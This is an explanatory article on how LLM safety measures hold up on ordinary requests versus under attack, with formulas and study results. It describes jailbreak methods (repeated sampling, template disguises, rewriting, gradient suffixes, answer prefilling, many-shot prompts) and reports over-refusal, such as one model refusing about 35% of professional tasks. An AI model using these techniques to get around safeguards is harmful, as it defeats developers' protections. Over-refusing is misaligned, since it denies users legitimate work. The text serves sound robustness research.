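# Adversarial robustness and typical-case performance of LLM safety measures

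## What average-case and worst-case safety mean, and how each is measured

Large language models learn to predict and produce text by training on very large collections of it. A chat model, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Because the training text includes material on weapons, fraud and hacking, a chat model without safety training will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Developers add safety measures to prevent this, and these usually reduce the number of harmful answers to ordinary requests. It is much less clear how well they work against someone who keeps trying to get around them, and researchers disagree on whether further spending narrows or widens the gap between performance on ordinary requests and performance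 against such a person.

Average-case safety, or typical-case safety, is how rarely a system gives harmful output on the requests it normally receives. Worst-case safety is how it behaves on the most damaging input that any allowed attacker could send. Nobody can try every input, so researchers study adversarial robustness, which is how well a safety measure holds against someone who searches for inputs that defeat it, at a stated budget. "The gap" is the difference between average-case safety and adversarial robustness.

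Most developers combine several kinds of safety measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that would be rated more highly. If the raters mark down harmful answers, the model learns to refuse. Constitutional training replaces many of the human ratings with a model's judgements, based on a written list of principles. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) traces RLHF to Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and the constitutional method to Bai and colleagues (2022), and credits such training with substantially better resistance to harmful requests.

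Prompt hardening changes the text around the input without changing the trained model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Even plain safety instructions have some effect. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the standing instructions used on the claude.ai website than without them.

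A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Some filters now monitor the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes classifiers that do this on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI layers trained refusals, filters and later detection of abuse, so any safety score depends on which layers were switched on. The company ran its published jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 and the later GPT-6 Astra without the production filters.

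### Averages over requests

Chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal ninety-nine times and get an answer the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Write h(x) for the elicitation probability of harmful output on request x, and D for the distribution from which requests come. Then:

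average-case risk = E[h(x)], with x drawn from D

E is the expected value, or long-run average. If some harms are worse than others, weighting h(x) by severity gives expected harm instead of a plain rate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of D. The most literal choice is real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its paper on the method, treats such a rate as a forecast of the rate after release. When OpenAI checked the simulation against real traffic for the previous model, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rarer categories.

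OpenAI also publishes scores on conversations it chose because existing models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates there do not represent ordinary traffic. Many academic studies use a different D, a fixed list of harmful requests put to the model directly. A model that fails on 1% of such a list can still have a tiny failure rate over all traffic, since most people never ask for anything on the list. Jailbreaking studies usually compare the failure rate on these direct requests with the rate under attack.

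Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful answers can establish. To rule out a 1% harm rate with less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, a test needs 299 prompts with no harmful answers, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. But at the harassment rate above, 8.6 in 100,000, a test of 520 representative prompts (the size of AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests) would produce no violations about 96% of the time, even though a million turns would contain about 86. More generally, Kaur finds that even 100,000 roughly independent prompts with no harmful answers cannot double the odds that a developer has halved a harm, if that harm occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

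### The worst input, and the worst input within a budget

An attacker has no reason to draw requests from D. If S is the set of inputs the attacker can send, then:

worst-case risk = max h(x), over every x in S

The standard way of setting such a maximum against a developer's efforts comes from research on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a robust classifier as a single problem, of a type that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

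min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing, for each image, the change δ from an allowed set S that makes L largest. The developer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep this maximum low on average. A low enough average guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network. Reaching such a low average proved difficult. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

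The inner problem is much harder for language models. For images, S was a small range around each pixel's value. A person attacking a chat model can send almost any text, in any language, over many turns, and no one knows how to search that set completely. A failed attack therefore does not rule out a better one, and a successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

The budgeted version is more practical:

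budgeted risk at B = max P(a succeeds), over every attacker a whose cost is at most B

The budget B can be measured in attempts, computing power, working hours or money. When B allows only one undisguised request, the budgeted risk is close to the average-case rate on direct harmful requests. The risk rises towards the worst case as B grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a figure of almost this form, the "worst-case defender success rate", in which the model passes a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. The maximum is taken only over the attackers that OpenAI had built, and any test is limited in the same way to the attackers available.

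Jones and colleagues define worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among n requests drawn from one distribution, and they forecast it for large n from small samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is useful for a developer who expects heavy traffic of a known kind, but it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal, because that attacker's requests no longer come from the same distribution.

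Budget is only one part of what an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Weights: the attacker holds the model's parameters and can compute which changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- Scores: the attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
- Text only: the attacker sees nothing but the finished answer, as an ordinary user does.

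Keeping a model's weights secret helps, but attacks built on one model can also work on another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used the weights of one open model to build attacks that succeeded on 15% of harmful goals when tried on a different model.

It also matters who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the developer built the model to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user. The harm is often an action the model takes, such as sending out private data or deleting files.

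Tests also differ in whether the attack responds to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, usually taken from a list of attacks that worked on older models. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence and revised based on the responses it gets. Only an adaptive test comes near the maximum in the formulas above, and defences that looked almost perfect on static lists have often failed under adaptive attack.

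### The price of refusing too much

A chat model can trivially minimise worst-case harm by refusing everything. The image classifiers could not do this, because an unanswered image counted as an error. The usual harm scores for chat models count a refusal as a success, so a second score is needed to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A model that has learned to avoid violent-sounding words may refuse to answer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) lists test sets built to measure over-refusal, including XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that sound alarming.

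Strict safeguards can make a model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long professional work. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to an older model. Lenient safeguards can let through more harmful answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models. A model can improve on both measures, though. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra both safer on harmful requests and less prone to refuse legitimate ones than its earlier models. A claim of better robustness means little without the over-refusal rate, because a developer can improve robustness by making the model refuse more requests, including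 legitimate ones.

### Many attempts

The simplest budget is a number of tries. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

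A 99% refusal rate offers little protection against a script that can repeat a request many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, extend this calculation to 392 attempts and get 98%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for every request. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from repeated attacks on several leading models and found that the formula fit each harmful request well individually. The average over many requests rose more slowly because a few requests were very resistant. For example, if half of all requests have p = 2% and the other half can never succeed, the mean is still 1%,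 but a hundred attempts break only 43% of requests, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

Adaptive attacks provide similar evidence. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tracked an automated method that rewrites its attack after each failure. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the number had dropped sharply by the third. If p were a constant 1%, the number of successes would be almost equal at each step. We can't tell from the counts alone whether later attempts are less likely to succeed on a given goal, or whether the easy goals fall first and leave the hard ones.

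A short test can be misleading about the risk at a thousand attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a hundred attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, estimated p for each request, and used the formula to predict the results of a thousand attempts. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and nearly always too low. If all hundred attempts on a request fail, its estimated p is zero, and the formula predicts that further attempts will always fail. Modelling how p varies across requests cut the error to 1.7 points. This model implies that the share of requests that have resisted every attempt shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this, having found no clean power law. The correction has therefore worked for a tenfold extrapolation,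 but much longer ones remain doubtful.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capitalization did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

### Why the size of the gap depends on the measure

Published attack success rates do not show many of these choices. Despite the name, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, such a rate normally measures the share of harmful goals that an attacker reached, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. One study reported 89% for its own method, with 392 sampled answers per goal, and 31% for a rival, with one answer per goal. Errors by the judge also distort the rate. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and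 an automatic judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions. Measuring the gap between average-case and worst-case safety therefore requires the same goals and the same judge for both, and a stated number of attempts for each.

Even perfect measurements leave room for opposite verdicts. Suppose that safety training cuts harmful answers to direct requests from 40% to 1%, while success under attack falls from 100% to 99%. Both rates improved, and yet the difference between them grew from 60 points to 98. It does not take a clever attacker to produce these numbers. If every request has the same p and attempts are independent, someone who merely repeats the direct request up to 458 times will do it:

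| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to one direct request | 40% | 1% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 99.4% | 9.6% |
| Gap at 10 attempts | 59 points | 9 points |
| At least one success in 458 attempts | 100% | 99% |
| Gap at 458 attempts | 60 points | 98 points |
| Average attempts needed per success | 2.5 | 100 |

Every row of the table uses the same models and the same attacker. When the attacker was allowed ten attempts, the training nearly closed the gap, but at 458 attempts it widened the gap by more than half. Kaur makes the related point that an attack which nearly always succeeds, against safe and unsafe models alike, cannot be used to distinguish between them.

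The last row instead measures the effort an attack takes, which the training increased fortyfold. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measures of this sort, using the computer security term "work factor" for the effort an adversary must spend to break a system. They note that if a test allows ten attempts, a model that complies on the first and one that complies only on the tenth both score 100%. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, and their main summary figure is the number needed to succeed on half of all harmful goals. This figure still depends on the attack. They compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, and an attack that rewrites its prompts needed about 40% more computation against the version with extra training. But an attack that uses the model's weights succeeded on half of the goals within ten steps against that version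 and not against the original.

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power and test only whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. They reason that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the cryptographic sense. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that makes attacks expensive enough can deter them without being perfect. A fortyfold increase in the number of attempts needed is trivial if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but serious if each takes an expert an afternoon, so some testers count expert hours or dollars instead of operations.

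Which measure matters also depends on the harm. According to *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, so long as hateful output is rare in practice. For harms of that kind, the average-case rate is the relevant measure. Jones and colleagues instead consider cases such as instructions for chemical weapons, where one success among billions of requests could be catastrophic.

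## Human-feedback training: one model tested at each stage of training

Early evidence on human-feedback training was encouraging. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) analysed 38,961 attempts by human testers to get harmful output from models of three sizes, between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters. It compared four kinds of model: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that drafted several answers and kept the best-scoring ones, and one trained with RLHF. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference to the other three kinds.

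That experiment compared finished models, so we can't tell from it which part of the training produced the result. Most developers release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI released more for its Tülu 3 family of chat models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the model from each stage of training, along with the training data. Other researchers have since attacked the model from each stage separately.

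### How training makes refusal likely

Training starts from a base model, which only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of good answers to a set of prompts more probable. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a refusal. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data concerned safety or other requests that a model should decline, and some of them used a jailbreak to make a harmful request. When Lambert and colleagues left this data out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other skills stayed about the same.

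RLHF adds comparisons between answers. For a prompt x, a person or a judging model picks the better of two answers, so that there is a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The developer trains a second network, the reward model r, to predict these choices by maximising:

log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals get higher scores. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to increase:

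average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. It keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly it does so. This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to:

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

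where π_ref is the starting model. Suppose for simplicity that the model can only refuse or comply. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward between refusing and complying. If Δ is five times β, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and a model that complied with 40% of plain harmful requests would now comply with about 0.45%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the substitute for RLHF that Tülu 3 uses, comes from the same solution. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When we put this into the reward model's objective, the prompt term cancels, because both answers have the same prompt. This leaves an objective with no reward model in it:

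log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The developer can therefore train the chat model directly on pairs of answers, which is simpler and faster. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each logarithm by the answer's length to reduce the usual bias towards long answers.

This mathematics applies to any preferences, whether or not they are about safety. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), had even less to do with safety, since it rewarded the model for solving a maths problem correctly or for obeying an instruction that a program could check.

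### Attacking each stage

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They were part of a larger study of ten open models with three automated attacks:

- A template attack puts the request into one of eight known disguises, chosen at random. It makes no use of the model's earlier answers.
- A rewriting attack has a second language model rephrase the request after each failure.
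- A gradient attack uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening more likely.

Each attack could send at most ten queries per harmful goal, but the computation per query differs between attacks. The gradient attack, for instance, tests 128 candidate strings before it sends one. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and used the counts to draw a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. The curve plots the share of goals reached against the average computation per goal as the query limit rises from one to ten. They also report the computation needed to reach half of the goals and the average efficiency, which is the risk an attack gains per unit of computation.

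The first two rows of the table are from Lambert and colleagues and give the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. The other rows give Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for the same models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful goals.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | not tested | 1.6% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | not tested | 11.7% | 30.3% | 38.0% |
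| Gradient attack, up to 10 queries | 100% | 31% | 52% | 54% |
| Rewriting attack, up to 10 queries | 100% | 42% | 75% | 79% |
| Template attack, up to 10 queries | 100% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Trillions of operations for the template attack to reach half of the goals | 9.2 | 52.4 | 40.9 | 25.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced most of the safety improvement, and the later stages reversed part of it. By the end, the template attack, the crudest of the three, succeeded on nine goals out of ten. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen a much smaller change, with the failure rate rising from 1.6% to 5.3%. The gap between plain requests and the template attack grew from about 48 percentage points after SFT to about 85 after RLVR. In relative terms, though, failures on plain requests more than tripled, while the template attack's success rate did not quite double.

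The training as a whole made every attack require more computation, even though a success rate of 90% looks close to the base model's 100%. To reach half of the goals, the template attack needed almost three times as much computation against the finished model as against the base model. The rewriting attack needed over six times as much, and the gradient attack over eight times.

The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark and in a 70-billion-parameter version of the model. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 goals that partly overlaps with the first, the three attacks succeeded on 34%, 40% and 51% of goals after SFT and on 58%, 78% and 88% after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version. Its failure rate on plain requests rose from 1.2% after SFT to 2.2% at the end of training, and its failure rate on fixed jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 32.3%.

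### How far to trust the comparison

The gap of 85 points is only approximate, because the two teams used different judges and different selections from HarmBench. The larger worry is that Ehghaghi and colleagues used a small language model to judge, after every query, whether the answer was harmful. An attack stops at its first success, so a single safe answer misjudged as harmful is enough to count a goal as reached. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would count 26% of goals as reached after ten independent queries, even against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

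The judge made such a mistake in one of the paper's examples. The rewriting attack started from a request about pirated downloads and drifted to an ordinary question about sharing open-source software. The judge saw only the latest question and the model's harmless reply, and marked the attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked automatic judges against 6,442 human-verified samples. On the output of attacks, the judges were only slightly better than chance and tended to overestimate the attacks' success. The absolute rates in the table may therefore be too high. The ranking of the stages is more reliable, because Lambert and colleagues found the same decline between SFT and the final model on fixed jailbreaks with a different judge.

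The ranking of the attacks is less certain. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave Tülu 3's safety training to 75 small base models, twice each. Two copies trained from the same base model failed on almost the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the two base models had the same training data but different random seeds. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of these pairs. All four versions of Tülu 3 that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked descend from a single base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. This makes the comparison between stages cleaner, but the template attack's lead at the final stage could be specific to that base model.

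This is also not a clean test of RLHF. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fitted the model too closely to a fixed set of preferences with few adversarial prompts, and that rewarding correct answers can weaken refusals as a side effect. Both explain how training for other purposes weakens safety, but they do not show what would have happened if raters had scored harmlessness, as they do in RLHF for safety. The models are small by current standards, and none of the three attacks was designed against a particular defence.

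### Extra training aimed at safety

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL comes closer to a test of deliberately devoting training to safety. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it another round of reinforcement learning on harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. A filter rated the safety of each answer. When the reward depended on safety alone, the model learned to refuse 96.6% of the test prompts. The team then added a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty to the reward.

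On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, this second version did very well. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 86.5% according to one judge and from 64.7% to 98.1% according to another, while explicit refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. The improvement was much less even when Ehghaghi and colleagues used attacks that could try up to ten times:

| Success within 10 queries | Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | SafeRL, HarmBench | Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | SafeRL, JailbreakBench |
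|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 36% | 67% | 28% | 63% |
| Rewriting attack | 98% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Template attack | 86% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

The extra training clearly helped against rewriting attacks, although the original model was more robust when the attacker had little computation available. The small fall in the success of template attacks on HarmBench is within the margin of error, and there is no fall on JailbreakBench. The computation that template attacks needed to reach half of the HarmBench goals did rise slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations.

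The gradient attack became much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas a gradient attack finds strings that hardly resemble language. This explains why the training might fail to help, but not really why it made the model more vulnerable to the attack. Nobody has tested this, but the penalty for refusing may have made the model more likely to begin its answers agreeably, which is what the gradient attack is designed to produce.

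The benefits also varied by subject. Under the template attack, safety training made the model considerably harder to break on harassment, but on cybercrime and illegal activities the attacker gained more per unit of computation than before. Against the safety-trained model, reaching half of the goals took about five times as much computation for harassment, the hardest category, as for cybercrime, the easiest. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the likely cause, since public safety datasets cover some harms over three times as heavily as others.

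### Larger and newer models

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 chat models at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gradient attack's success rate fell with model size, from 99% to 81% to 73%. The rewriting attack's fell only from 99% to 97%, and the template attack's from 99% to 94%. The gradient attack needed twenty times as much computation to reach half of the goals on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase would have occurred even if the larger model had been no better at refusing, because a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation to run. An attacker who pays a fixed price per query would see little of the increase.

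The 7-billion-parameter model looked reasonably safe on plain requests, though the result depends on the benchmark. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safe answers to 94.8% of the requests in AdvBench, while Lambert and colleagues found that the model refused 84.1% of those in HarmBench. It was much less safe under ten rewritten or disguised queries.

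*Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports that, across three small Qwen models, direct harmful requests succeeded less often as model size increased, but jailbreaks succeeded more often on average. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (3 billion), the success rate of direct requests fell from 7.9% to 0.8%, while the average across five kinds of jailbreak rose from 34% to 50%. A gradient attack succeeded 80% of the time at every size. Average jailbreak success may have risen partly because larger models can follow complicated jailbreaks that confuse smaller ones.

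Robustness has improved more from one generation of models to the next than with model size within a generation. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that attack success rates on HarmBench were 40.2% lower for newer models than for older ones. Because the newer models might have seen HarmBench during training, the survey also tested a new set of requests, where the reduction was still 36.0%. Training two older models directly on HarmBench lowered attack success on both sets, but by less. *SoK* attributes the rest of the improvement to better data, several rounds of safety training, and red-teaming (paid or in-house attacks on a model before release). This is the best evidence here that spending on safety makes models somewhat more robust, although the newer models still had weaknesses.

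### Why plain requests improve more than disguised ones

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can exploit this by adding a harmless-looking instruction, such as how to begin the answer, to a harmful request. The model then cannot easily follow the instruction and still refuse the request.

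In the ideal RLHF model, the compliance rate after training can depend heavily on the rate before training. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of refusal by 148 and cut compliance with a plain request from 40% to 0.45%. Suppose an attacker disguises the request in a way that raises the untrained model's chance of complying to 99%. With the same difference in reward, training again multiplies the odds of refusal by 148, but compliance falls only to 40% because the model started much further from refusing.

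The example assumes that the reward model penalises harm just as strongly when the request is disguised. Wei and colleagues' second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training often fails to carry over to disguised requests. Pretraining covers a far wider range of languages, formats and codes than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for this explanation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that the model resists individually.

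Developers can reduce the mismatch by adding more kinds of disguise to the safety data, as Tülu 3's developers did, though an attacker can look for a kind that they left out. More data helps less with competing objectives, because users want a model that follows instructions. SafeRL's designers encountered this conflict between safety and following instructions when their safest version refused nearly everything.

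### Refusal in the first words

A third explanation is that the training may act mainly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very improbable just by making its first few tokens improbable. If the model nearly always begins with an apology, a refusal will usually follow.

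*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This is enough to make the model refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. But some services let the user write the opening words of the model's answer, and an attacker can use this to skip the part that training changed. The gradient attack has the same effect indirectly, by searching for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely.

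Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway. They also proposed restricting how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first tokens. This keeps a customer's further training from removing the refusals, but the refusals still depend on those first few tokens.

Later work suggests that training can make refusal extend deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a form of DPO that introduces examples in stages, and measured how strongly this training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times that of standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models were also more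 resistant than standard DPO models to attacks that supplied the opening words of the answer.

A model may also contain usable information about harm that its answers do not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then read the model's internal activity at that marker. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and increasingly so as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. This suggests that a developer could catch some harmful answers late without teaching the model anything new about harm. It is unclear how well this method would work against an attacker who knows about it and searches for a way around it.

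### Starting risk and growth with prompt length

A longer prompt could still overcome a deeper refusal. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts filled with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Models pick up patterns from examples in their prompts, and with enough of these examples they complied too. Five examples had little or no effect on the models of the time, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, but about 128 were enough for every model tested to adopt the harmful behaviour on a set of personality questions.

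The effect of adding examples followed a regular curve. For n examples:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is large when a harmful answer is improbable. C sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls as the prompt grows, and K sets its floor. Anil and colleagues tracked these numbers through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, which made harmful answers less likely in response to short prompts, but neither lowered α or noticeably changed K.

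How much this helps the defender depends on α. If K is zero, the attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples to bring the left-hand side down to some level L. Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by four when α is 0.5, and by sixteen when α is 0.25. Anil and colleagues accept that this may be enough for a model that can only read short prompts. But some models could already read millions of tokens, and adding a second type of jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed. Larger models also tended to have a higher α, so their resistance fell faster.

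Training on the attack itself had the same limitation. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten bad examples, using supervised fine-tuning and, separately, reinforcement learning. The starting level improved again, but α stayed about the same. In one test, placing a warning before and after the prompt worked far better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% at 205 examples, although they did not check whether it made the model less useful. They also cite a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a model is capable of.

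The same question arises for attackers who repeat short prompts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) tried many random variations of each request and found that success also rose along a power law in the number of attempts. The exponent was similar for many models while the starting level varied widely, which would suggest that models differ mainly in how well they resist the first few attempts. *Escaping Alignment* found no clean power law. In its data, the exponent climbs from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts.

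There is slight evidence that some training can change the rate of growth. In a LessWrong discussion of *best of n jailbreaking*, a commenter notes that circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, changed the exponent slightly compared with an ordinary Llama 3 model. Anil and colleagues also did not rule out that a different kind of training might succeed where more of the same had not, but they expected this to be hard to do without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

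## Mathematical results on rare behaviour and on filtering

Tests cover only the attacks someone has tried, so several groups have looked for proofs about what training or filtering can achieve against any attack. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it out.

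### Rare behaviour as part of a mixture

Wolf and colleagues treat the model's probability distribution over text, before it receives any prompt, as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋. The two parts might reflect different sources of training text, some toxic and some polite. Safety training lowers α. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on the behaviour in question.

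The theorem has two conditions. After every possible prompt, the ill-behaved part must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two parts must also stay distinguishable: on text drawn from P₋, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must exceed a positive number β, however long the text already is. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is:

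(1/β) · [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

The logarithms are natural ones. The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s:

odds of the ill-behaved part = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A sentence more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises these odds. Over n sentences drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the odds rises by more than βn on average, so at least one text of that length must raise it by that much. Once the odds are high enough, the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

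The table sets ε to 0.1 and compares two values of α.

| | α = 1 in 100 | α = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log(1/α) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Prompt length in the theorem if β = 1 | 8.3 sentences | 12.9 sentences |
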